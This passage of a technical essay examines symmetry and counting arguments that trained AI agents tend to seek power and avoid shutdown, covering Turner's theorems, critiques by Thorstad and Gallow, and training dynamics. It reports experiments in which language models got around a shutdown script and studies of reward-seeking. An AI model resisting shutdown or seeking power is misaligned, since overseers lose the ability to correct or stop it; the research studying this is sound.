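and permuted the weights $\alpha_i$ instead of the rewards of individual states.

The tendency still holds in one of Turner's small worlds. The agent can go left, to a blank cell and then a triangle, or right, to a blank cell and then a circle or a star. It can stay in any cell indefinitely, and it maximises average reward. Each shape has a weight, which is the reward for being in its cell, and a blank cell gives 0. If the three weights differ and at least one is positive, the agent goes to the shape with the highest weight. That shape is the triangle in one-third of the arrangements of the weights and the circle or the star in the rest. If no weight is positive, staying in a blank cell is optimal, and both sides have one. Going right is therefore optimal for at least two-thirds of every orbit. If each cell could have its own reward, the theorem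 would guarantee this for only half of every orbit, as it did for the choice between two and three terminal states.

In another world, the reward depends on the agent's coordinates, $r = \alpha_1 x + \alpha_2 y$. From $(0,0)$, going left leads to $(-1,0)$ and then $(-1,-1)$, while going right leads to $(1,0)$ and then $(1,1)$.

| Weights on $x$ and $y$ | Best reward on the left | Best reward on the right |
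|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 and −2 | 3 | −1 |
| −2 and −1 | 3 | −2 |

Swapping the weights never changes the agent's direction here, so the agent goes right for every weighting in one orbit and left for every weighting in another. An extra cell at $(2,2)$ would give the right-hand side more states, but an agent with negative weights would still go left.

The two worlds differ in whether swapping states has the same effect as renaming features. In the first, swapping the triangle's cell with the circle's changes the features in the same way as swapping the names of the two shapes. In the second, swapping the left-hand cells with the right-hand ones reverses the signs of both coordinates, which no renaming of $x$ and $y$ can do. If reversing the signs of both weights also gave a plausible goal, the two sides would be balanced again.

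Turner applied the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent should learn to gather that resource, and permuting the weights leaves at least one positive. If all the weights are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away, after which it has no reason to care whether it loses. A commenter objected that an agent with a large stock might first have to build more facilities or cripple its opponent to get rid of everything. Turner agreed that this could happen in other versions of the game but said it would not in the standard one, where players start with little.

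Coarse features can also weaken a tendency. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, swapping the two weights gives an even split between survival and death, although a count over states might favour survival by a thousand to one.

### The parallel with no free lunch

A theorem in optimisation theory depends on the same closure condition. It concerns methods that search a finite set of points for a function's lowest value, testing one point at a time and never repeating a test. The original no-free-lunch theorem states that all such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. A sharper version from 2001 states that this holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. For example, if one of eight points is the best and each is equally likely to be it, every method needs 4.5 tests on average to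 find it.

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. Let $X$ be the set of points and $Y$ the set of possible costs. Two functions belong to the same orbit exactly when they take each cost equally often, so an orbit corresponds to a way of dividing $|X|$ points among $|Y|$ costs. There are

$$m = \binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}$$

such ways. A closed set has to contain each orbit completely or not at all, which gives $2^m - 1$ non-empty closed sets. The number of functions is $|Y|^{|X|}$, so the closed sets make up this share of all non-empty sets:

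$$\frac{2^m - 1}{2^{|Y|^{|X|}} - 1}$$

For one-bit Boolean functions, we can check the formula by hand. The four functions form three orbits, namely the two constant functions on their own and the other two together, which gives seven closed sets out of 15. The share then falls very quickly:

| Input bits | Functions | Orbits | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
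| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 256 | 9 | 511 | $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{-75}$ |

This rarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from weighting all sets of functions equally, which isn't how people choose problems. Igel and Toussaint argue more convincingly that real problems usually have some notion of neighbouring points and a limit on how much the cost can change between them. Suppose four points in a row have costs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and neighbours may differ by at most 1. Exchanging the second and fourth points gives 0, 3, 2 and 1, which breaks the limit. Likewise, if designers always give similar situations similar rewards, the set of goals they might choose is not closed under permutation, unless all its members are constant.

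Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the no-free-lunch theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All methods then perform equally well exactly when the prior gives the same probability to every member of an orbit. The same invariance turns the power-seeking count into a probability. Any unevenness within an orbit breaks the no-free-lunch result because it is an equality, but the power-seeking theorems give an inequality, and a majority of $n$ to one can hold despite a bias of up to a factor of $n$.

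If the set of plausible goals is not closed under permutation, the proof that most of them favour power-seeking no longer applies, but most of them may still favour it, as with the triangle, circle and star. The rarity of closed sets is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the power-seeking results. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that many researchers used this reason to conclude that no-free-lunch results matter little for practical search.

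### Can symmetry choose the prior?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed deriving a prior from the symmetries of a problem instead of simply declaring all cases equally likely. Under his principle of transformation groups, any change that leaves the problem as stated the same must also leave the prior the same. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) examines Jaynes's best-known example, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

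Bertrand gave three answers. Choosing a point on the rim and a random direction gives 1/3, choosing a random distance from the centre along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

Jaynes observed that the puzzle doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so the answer should not depend on them. Let $r$ be the distance of the chord's midpoint from the centre and $R$ the circle's radius. Independence of orientation and size restricts the probability density of the midpoint to the form

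$$f(r) = \frac{q\, r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}$$

for some constant $q$. The chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within $R/2$ of the centre, which has probability $2^{-q}$. Bertrand's methods for 1/2 and 1/4 fit this form, with $q = 1$ and $q = 2$, but the method for 1/3 does not. Independence of position then gives $q = 1$ and an answer of 1/2. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor and got results consistent with this.

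Drory objects that the last step already assumes the chord is made by throwing a straw. A straw thrown without regard to the circle can cross both the circle and a shifted copy of it, and Jaynes requires the two resulting chords to follow the same distribution. If the chord is selected another way, the same symmetries take a different mathematical form. Drory shows that each of Bertrand's three answers follows from independence of orientation, size and position, given a suitable way of selecting the chord, so the symmetries determine the answer only once the selection method is specified.

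The fork has the same ambiguity. If the layout is part of the problem, Jaynes's method requires the prior to treat only R1 and R2 alike. If the problem mentions only the set of attainable long-run outcomes, the prior must treat L, R1 and R2 alike. The second version corresponds to throwing straws without looking at the circle, because it assumes that whatever selects the goal ignores the layout. But a designer who adds a shutdown state usually has a purpose for it and takes it into account.

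### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad calls facts about permuted values "motivationally inert". The agent in Thorstad's example values the shutdown state O at 3 and no other state at more than 2. There are 1,680 ways to assign its values to the eight states. Under average reward, avoiding shutdown is strictly better in 1,210 of them, shutdown is strictly better in 321, and 149 are ties. These counts don't change what the actual agent does, which is to shut down.

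Thorstad considers what seems the most natural defence, that this agent is lucky because slightly different training could have given it one of the other arrangements, most of which avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies with the analogy of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Permuting these values would make that person a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have had the permuted values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes crime more likely. Thorstad argues that, similarly, a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

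One reply is that the count describes the uncertainty of people who don't know what the agent values, and was not meant to explain the agent's motives. These people need some prior even if the agent's own values are fixed. This answers the objection that the count is inert, but it doesn't settle whether an invariant prior is reasonable.

The other concerns how well designers can aim. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Suppose a designer wants an agent that accepts shutdown and succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent instead gets a random member of the intended goal's orbit, and a share $q$ of the orbit avoids shutdown. Then

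$$\Pr(\text{avoids shutdown}) = \varepsilon q$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a share of three-quarters gives a risk of 7.5 per cent, and a share close to one gives nearly 10 per cent. The number of ways to avoid shutdown matters only after something has gone wrong, so adding more can never raise the risk above 10 per cent, as Thorstad's analogy suggests.

Turner has also argued that the more ways there are to get a goal wrong, the more likely we are to have got it wrong. This is a different model, in which each wrong goal has its own chance of replacing the right one. If the intended goal is 1,000 times as likely as each of $n$ wrong ones, the probability of a wrong goal is $n/(n+1000)$, which is about 1 per cent for ten wrong goals and 50 per cent for a thousand.

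The dispute is over whether additional bad goals increase the risk of failure or share a fixed risk. A designer who gets a sign wrong makes the same mistake however many states the environment has, which fits a fixed risk. But if training only rules out goals that don't fit the agent's past behaviour, a richer environment may leave more wrong goals in place, and the risk would then grow. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs assumptions about how the agent learns and what it learns from. The reply about designers is itself an assumption of this kind, so it doesn't remove that need.

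### An agent with random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects and asks how much follows from it. The target is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of goals call for the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number $D(W)$ to every way $W$ that the world could turn out. Three conditions make these desires random:

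- Sia's desire for each outcome has the same mean $\mu$.
- It is as likely to lie a given distance above $\mu$ as below it.
- The desires for different outcomes are independent.

Sia chooses the act $A$ with the highest expected value, where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ after that act:

$$U(A) = \sum_W P_A(W)\, D(W)$$

Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The reason is a symmetry, but not a permutation. The difference in value between two acts is

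$$U(A) - U(B) = \sum_W \big[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\big]\big[D(W) - \mu\big]$$

Reflecting every desire about $\mu$ leaves the prior unchanged and reverses the sign of this difference. Every set of desires that favours $A$ therefore has an equally probable counterpart that favours $B$.

This doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorems. In the fork, suppose Sia's desires concern only where she ends up, with the same distribution for each terminal state. She is as likely to prefer L to R1 as the reverse, and likewise for L and R2, but she goes left only if she prefers L to both, which has probability 1/3. Reversing her desires swaps the best outcome with the worst, so this symmetry makes her equally likely to prefer either of two outcomes, but it doesn't make her best outcome equally likely to be in either of two sets.

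With more than two acts, Gallow finds three biases. The first favours acts that leave less to chance. If the desires are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the value of an act has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

Averaging over many outcomes pulls an act's value towards the mean, which makes the act less likely to be the best. This effect is largest when the act is compared with one whose outcome is certain. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, two others each spread their probability evenly over four outcomes, and no two acts share an outcome. Sia chooses the certain act with a probability of about 40 per cent and each of the others with about 30 per cent. The certain act also has about a 40 per cent chance of being the worst of the three.

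The second bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered one of five prizes each day and must either take it or wait for the next. If her desires for the prizes have the same distribution, the first is the one she wants most with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5.

The third favours keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and changing her desires would make her choose $a$. She can get the better of two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but only one outcome if she changes them. If all three outcomes have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

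Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. A bias towards having more choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette. If there are at most two rounds and her desires are normally distributed with equal spread, the probability that she plays at least once is about 64 per cent, because her desire to be alive is as random as any other. Gallow also notes that eliminating humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

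A critic replied that comparing two acts at a time misses the point, because almost all of the best plans could begin with improving technology even though any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow's own example of the prizes works this way, so the size of the effect depends on how many plans begin with each act. In exchanges with critics, Gallow was not at all confident about the effect of randomly chosen desires when early power helps later, and had no idea which bias would be stronger in one such case.

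The independence condition is a more serious weakness. It allows Sia to love having one paperclip and hate having two. Suppose she can make one unit of any of ten products now, or acquire resources first and then make two units of any one of them. If her desires for all twenty outcomes are independent and identically distributed, she is equally likely to do either. Suppose instead that each product has an independent random weight, positive or negative with equal probability, and that her desire for an outcome is the weight times the number of units. She may also make nothing. Acquiring resources is then better whenever at least one weight is positive, which has probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 99.9 per cent. Both priors are symmetric between products, but under the second, an agent who likes a product always prefers two units of it to one.

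Gallow defends the random model as the most natural and charitable reading of the thesis, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The weighted products are one answer, but they rely on an assumption about what agents value, and they assume that agents give up nothing to acquire resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that even an agent that wants power may not want it strongly enough to destroy everyone else. For example, a state that seeks power may spare its competitors because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other states.

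## What do symmetry arguments say about trained policies?

Symmetry arguments can predict how often training produces each kind of policy, but not what a particular run will produce. An optimal policy depends only on the environment and the reward function, whereas a trained policy also depends on the learning method and on chance. If a relabelling preserves the environment, the rewards and the learning method, training is equally likely to produce a policy and its relabelled version. The counting arguments need a different condition, because they change the rewards while keeping the environment fixed.

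### Training as a map

Training takes an environment, a reward function and a stream of random numbers, and returns a policy. Let $T(P, r)$ be the probability distribution over the policies that training produces for dynamics $P$ and reward function $r$. A learning method commutes with a relabelling $g$ if

$$T(gP, gr) = g\,T(P, r)$$

This means that relabelling the whole problem before training gives the same distribution as training first and then relabelling the policy.

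Q-learning with a table of estimates has this property if all estimates start equal and the learner breaks ties at random. In state $s$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest estimate, sees the reward and the next state $s'$, and updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a second learner trains on a relabelled copy of the problem. The two tables match at the start because every entry begins at the same value. While the tables match, so do the best actions, and both learners choose among them with the same probabilities. The relabelled next state then follows with the same probability as the original one and brings the same reward. Both learners change matching entries by the same amount, so the tables still match. The same argument applies at every step, so every training history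 is exactly as likely as its relabelled version.

The argument covers every relabelling, even the swap of L and R1 in the fork, because the relabelling also applies to the dynamics. It fails if the learner breaks ties by taking the first action on a fixed list, because the relabelling doesn't change that list.

If we permute only the rewards, the dynamics stay the same. The equation covers this case only when $gP = P$, that is, when $g$ is a transition automorphism. Then $T(P, gr) = g\,T(P, r)$, so relabelling the rewards relabels the trained policies, just as it relabels the optimal policies in the earlier result. Any other permutation of the rewards creates a new learning problem, which may be easier or harder than the old one.

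Suppose a Q-learner trains on the fork in three-step attempts, each beginning at start. One terminal state has a reward of 1, and every other state has 0. Until the learner finds the reward, its estimates all stay at zero and it chooses at random, so its first attempt reaches L with probability 1/2 and R1 or R2 with probability 1/4 each. The reward is therefore equally hard to find at R1 and R2, and easier to find at L.

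### Symmetric tasks and lopsided runs

If $g$ is an MDP automorphism, it preserves the rewards as well, and the equation becomes

$$T(P, r) = g\,T(P, r)$$

The distribution over trained policies is therefore symmetric, but the individual policies need not be. If R1 and R2 each give a reward of 1, the learner learns that R1 is valuable the first time it reaches R1, and that going left at J is valuable the second time. From then on it goes left at J every time. The same can happen with R2, so the learner settles on whichever state it reaches twice first. Half of all runs end with a policy that always goes to R1, and half with one that always goes to R2. Similarly, a walking robot with a symmetric body may learn to limp.

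This prediction is easy to test. Out of 100 independent runs, about 50 should settle on R1, with a standard deviation of 5. If 70 did, something in the training would almost certainly be favouring R1. But the symmetry does not imply that runs differ, because a learning method that always returned an even mixture of left and right at J would satisfy the same equation.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that training runs with the same setup can end up far apart, so one run can be a poor predictor of the next. Zhong trained a small language model 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. After every answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. One trained model claimed human-like feelings, another turned into a party loyalist, and a third wrote that its own draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy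 project.

No known symmetry exchanges these personas, so symmetry doesn't predict their frequencies. The starting model wasn't neutral either. When Zhong asked it to grade its own answers before training, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 responses, and 42 of those were nines. The Q-learner started from a blank table, but reinforcement learning on language models usually starts from a network that already produces some behaviours more often than others.

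### Which relabellings does a network respect?

A neural network has no table entry for each state. It receives a list of numbers $x$, and in a fully connected network the first layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $\Pi$ be a matrix that permutes the input numbers. Permuting the columns of $W$ in the same way cancels the change:

$$(W\Pi^{\top})(\Pi x) = Wx$$

If the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, $W\Pi^{\top}$ is as likely a starting point as $W$. For a single training example, the gradient of the error with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ depends on the input only through $Wx$. Permuting the inputs and the columns of $W$ in the same way leaves $\delta$ unchanged and turns the gradient into $\delta x^{\top}\Pi^{\top}$, so each step of gradient descent changes matching weights by equal amounts, and they stay equal throughout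 training. The order of the inputs therefore doesn't affect what a fully connected network is likely to learn.

Training a convolutional network does not commute with permutations of the pixels. The network applies one small filter to every patch of neighbouring pixels, and shuffling the image separates the neighbours. No rearrangement of the filter's weights can undo that. Li, Zhang and Arora proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2021) that this difference can greatly affect how many examples a network needs. With normally distributed initial weights, ordinary gradient training of a fully connected network commutes with every rotation of the input space, including permutations. Such a network therefore needs as many examples to learn a task as to learn any rotated version of it. For one simple task with $d$ input numbers, they showed that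 the number of examples it needs grows at least as fast as $d^2$, while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number.

The power-seeking theorems use permutations of states, which are usually very different from permutations of inputs. A black-and-white image of 2 by 2 pixels can show 16 patterns. If each pattern is a state, there are $16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$ state permutations, but only $4! = 24$ of them come from permuting the pixels. The two kinds of permutation coincide if each state has its own input, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others, but a network that learns from screen images has no such inputs. Such a network will learn some reward functions in an orbit much more easily than others.

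A symmetry of the environment may not be a symmetry of the learner. Swapping R1 and R2 in the fork means swapping left and right at J but not at start. A table can represent this swap because each state has its own entries. A network usually has one output for each action and shares weights between states, so what it learns at start affects what it does at J.

The smallest possible example has one adjustable number $w_s$ for each state and one number $b$ that all states share:

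$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{right} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{left} \mid s)} = w_s + b$$

All the parameters begin at zero. Let R1 and R2 give a reward of 1 and every other state 0, and let the agent follow the gradient of its expected return. At J both actions have the same expected return, so $w_{\mathrm{J}}$ never changes. At start, right is better, and the gradient raises $w_{\mathrm{start}}$ and $b$ equally. By the time the agent goes right at start with probability 99 per cent, $b$ has reached $\tfrac12 \ln 99 \approx 2.3$. The agent then also goes right at J with probability 91 per cent, and this preference appears in every run. Although R1 and R2 are exchangeable in the environment, the agent favours one of them because of what it learned at start.

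When a relabelling respects both the task and the network, the average over training runs is symmetric even if single runs are not. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves this for groups of infinitely wide networks that start from different random weights and train on data containing every transformed copy of every example. Their average prediction is equivariant at every stage of training, even on inputs unlike the training data, although the individual networks are not equivariant. The matching argument above explains why. The data are symmetric, so the distribution over trained networks is symmetric, and so is its mean. If each run settles on R1 or R2, the average over many runs gives each a probability of one half, but no single agent has to behave like that average.

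### When a learner can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires only that permuting some setting $\theta$, such as the reward function used in training, would redirect the outcome. The learning method doesn't have to commute with anything. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set $A$, and let $\Theta$ be the set of admissible settings. A setting favours $A$ over $B$ if $f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)$.

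A procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ by $n$ permutations if every orbit has permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions for each admissible setting $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

1. Every $\phi_i\theta$ favours $B$.
2. Every $\phi_i\theta$ is admissible.
3. Different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points: $\phi_i\theta \ne \phi_j\theta'$ if $i \ne j$ and $\theta'$ also favours $A$.

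The theorem then states that, among the admissible members of every orbit,

$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}$$

To prove this, suppose $m$ members of an orbit favour $A$. A permutation maps different settings to different settings, so each of the $n$ permutations turns these members into $m$ different ones that favour $B$. By the third condition, the results of different permutations don't overlap, so at least $nm$ members favour $B$. Excluding ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit's members therefore favour $B$.

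The proof doesn't assume optimality. One of the paper's examples is a procedure for Pac-Man that receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers shows that five numbers lead to survival and one leads to death. A procedure that chooses death whatever number it receives isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

For a trained agent, $f$ describes the whole training process, so retargetability is a property of the training, while power-seeking is a property of the policies it produces. Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for a simple learner that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and sticks with the one that looks best. Swapping one action's reward with that of each of the other four redirects the learner. So in every orbit, ignoring ties, the learner is more likely to settle on one of the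 other four than on the first action under at least four-fifths of the reward assignments.

This case is unusually easy because it involves a single choice with no later consequences. Every permutation of the actions is therefore a transition automorphism, so a learner that treats all actions alike must follow the exchange. In longer tasks, most exchanges are not automorphisms, and the first condition becomes a claim about how well the learner explores.

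The paper's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects keys and swords while avoiding traps. Suppose the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the items it holds at the end. According to the paper, DQN, an early deep version of Q-learning, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the weights. A reward outside that room cannot affect training if the agent never reaches it, so permuting the weights cannot make the agent leave.

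An agent that explores better might reach three more rooms, where there is a sword. In the first room it can finish with a key or with nothing. If both items have positive weight and the agent stays in the first room, the key must have the larger weight, and the agent will leave for the sword if the weights are exchanged. An optimal agent would leave under any positive weights, since in the paper it can also finish with both items. The exchange therefore matters only for learners that have not found this best combination.

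Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built for thorough exploration, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. Their evidence is partly informal arguments about what each algorithm can reach, and they did not train agents on permuted rewards.

### Most reward functions, but not most runs

The theorem counts the settings under which $B$ is more likely than $A$, but not by how much. For trained agents the difference can be large, as the Q-learner in the fork shows. Put a reward of 1 on one of the three terminal states, each with probability 1/3, and let the learner train for a fixed number of attempts. Afterwards it follows its estimates and again breaks ties at random:

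| Training attempts | Goes right if the reward is on L | Goes right if the reward is on R1 or R2 | Goes right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 1% | 81% | 54% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% | 67% |

From three attempts onwards, the procedure is retargetable from L to the other two terminal states by two permutations, and two of the three reward functions favour going right. But after three attempts, most trained agents go left. The learner follows a reward on L 75 per cent of the time and is barely affected by one on R1, because the value of that reward has to propagate back through one more state. Going right becomes more common than going left only with the ninth attempt. With long training, the frequency of going right approaches two-thirds, the figure for optimal policies.

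Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, a learning procedure that converges to one with a given majority will itself have that majority after a finite time. Here that happens after three attempts. To forecast the behaviour of actual agents, one has to wait longer or estimate how strongly training responds to each reward function.

### Which goals fit the training?

Training also rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar examine how the count changes for an agent that has behaved well throughout training. They assume that the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited. They also assume that training picks a member of this set uniformly at random.

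The allowed permutations rearrange only the rewards of unvisited states. With 100 states, 90 of them visited, this reduces the number of permutations from $100!$ to $10!$, or about 3.6 million.

The agent then arrives in a new state from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead elsewhere. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the reward of the shutdown state once. Other states may be recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to one such state, where a visit in the first step counts as 1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least as large as what those visits would bring:

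$$r(\text{shutdown}) \ge V\, r(\text{recurrent})$$

If $V$ is greater than 1, exchanging the two rewards makes staying on worth at least $V\,r(\text{shutdown})$ and shutting down worth only $r(\text{recurrent})$. Shutting down is then worth less, unless both rewards are zero and the exchange changes nothing. With $n$ recurrent states of this kind, the retargetability theorem gives a share of at least $n/(n+1)$ for avoiding shutdown, again ignoring ties.

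This doesn't require $\gamma$ to be very close to 1. If the agent can stay in the recurrent state forever, $V$ exceeds 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ as long as the agent gets there within 22 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 459 steps.

However, the result depends on shutdown giving its reward only once. In the fork, a terminal state gives its reward at every step. Suppose shutdown does the same, with a reward of 1 per step, and the alternative is a recurrent state with reward 0.9 that the agent can occupy only every other step, receiving no reward in between. Swapping the two rewards gives an average of 0.9 for shutdown and 0.5 for the alternative, so an agent that maximises average reward still shuts down.

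The argument that permuted goals stay compatible with training also has a gap. Krakovna and Kramar reason that changing the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change the rewards the agent received. But it can change whether the agent's actions were the best available. Suppose an agent in the fork always went left during training, so that it never saw J, R1 or R2. Let the reward be 1 in L, 5 in J and 0 in the other states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 4.5, so this goal fits the agent's behaviour. If we exchange the rewards of J and R1, going right is worth 40.5, and the goal no longer fits. The argument holds if no action in a training state can lead to the new states, for example because people move the agent to a new environment.

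### Does training pick goals at random?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Thorstad imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. The person has never been in this situation but has learned not to steal, so walks away. According to Thorstad, today's models generalise similarly, because they learn features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases.

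For reward functions, this means the rewards of new states are tied to those of familiar ones. If a reward is a weighted sum of features and training fixes all the weights, then training also fixes the reward of every new state. Swapping the rewards of two new states with different features then gives a goal that training has ruled out.

Some weights may remain free, as in CoinRun, the example that Krakovna and Kramar use. In this game the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Exchanging the weights of the coin and the end of the level therefore preserves every training reward, so a count over this exchange gives the two goals even odds. But when researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end, so the learning process had favoured one goal even though the training rewards fit both.

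Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against the uniform draw, but it doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown. That depends on whether training gives them enough experience of relevant cases, and Thorstad agrees that more experience with shutdown requests could make agents safer.

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, suggests that instructions affect whether models resist shutdown. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, three leading models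 stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

The new instructions didn't change which outcomes were open to a model that stayed on, so counting those outcomes can't explain why the rates fell so sharply or why Grok 4 differed from the other two.

### Reward as a goal and reward as a signal

Turner later raised a more basic objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It is easy to assume that an agent trained with a reward function wants that reward. But in a policy-gradient method, a common type of reinforcement learning, the reward only determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. In its simplest form, the update to the network's weights $w$ is

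$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_w \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed the action. The reward scales the size of the step, much as the step size $\alpha$ does. Nothing in the equation requires the network to represent the reward, let alone to value it.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward alone to the pizza alone. A 2023 note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment.

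Suppose a policy-gradient agent has learned to go to R1 in the fork. If we stop training and then move the reward to R2, the agent still goes to R1. Permuting the reward function can change the policy if we do it before training, but not after.

The objection affects some results in this section more than others. The equation for relabelled problems describes how training treats labels, so it holds whatever the agent's goal is. The retargetability theorem also holds, because it treats the reward function as a setting of the training process. But the theorem alone does not support a claim about goals. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that a trained agent's goal may not be its reward, and they connect the theorem to goals by speculating that different reward functions would give a capable agent different internal goals. Krakovna and Kramar's result is more vulnerable to the objection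 because it assumes that the agent has learned something equivalent to a reward function.

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply to this objection by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms to consider. A planner that compares possible futures by their predicted reward, for example, aims at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it.

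### Counting goals and following the training

A count gives every compatible goal the same weight. An account of training dynamics asks instead how common a behaviour is at the start and how strongly training reinforces it. In a simple model of reinforcement, behaviour $i$ begins with probability $p_i(0)$ and earns an average reward $R_i$, and after $t$ updates of strength $\eta$ its probability is

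$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\, e^{\eta t R_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\, e^{\eta t R_j}}$$

If two behaviours earn the same reward in training, their relative odds never change. Suppose 1,001 goals all fit the training equally well, and one starts out 10,000 times as likely as each of the others. That goal still has a probability of 91 per cent after training. The uniform draw is correct in this model only if the compatible goals were equally likely to begin with.

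Small differences in reward can also outweigh the starting odds. With $\eta = 1$, a behaviour that starts at one in a million but earns 0.1 more than its rival becomes as likely as that rival after about 138 updates. A real network doesn't choose from a fixed list of behaviours, and reinforcing one can strengthen others that share weights with it, as happened with the number $b$ in the fork.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. In this model, reward-seeking eventually dominates if the tasks are varied enough, however unlikely it is at the start. This prediction can't be derived by permuting rewards, because it depends on what the tasks have in common.

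Early evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compare stages of one model's training, so neither separates the effects of task variety from those of the amount of training.

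## What happens when symmetry is built into the learner?

An ordinary learner may treat mirrored situations differently, even in a perfectly symmetric task. Designers can prevent this by restricting the network to equivariant policies. We can then predict a trained policy's response in one situation from its response in the mirrored one. The restriction usually speeds up learning too, but it can make the learner fail if an obstacle or a joint limit breaks the symmetry.

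### Solving for the weights

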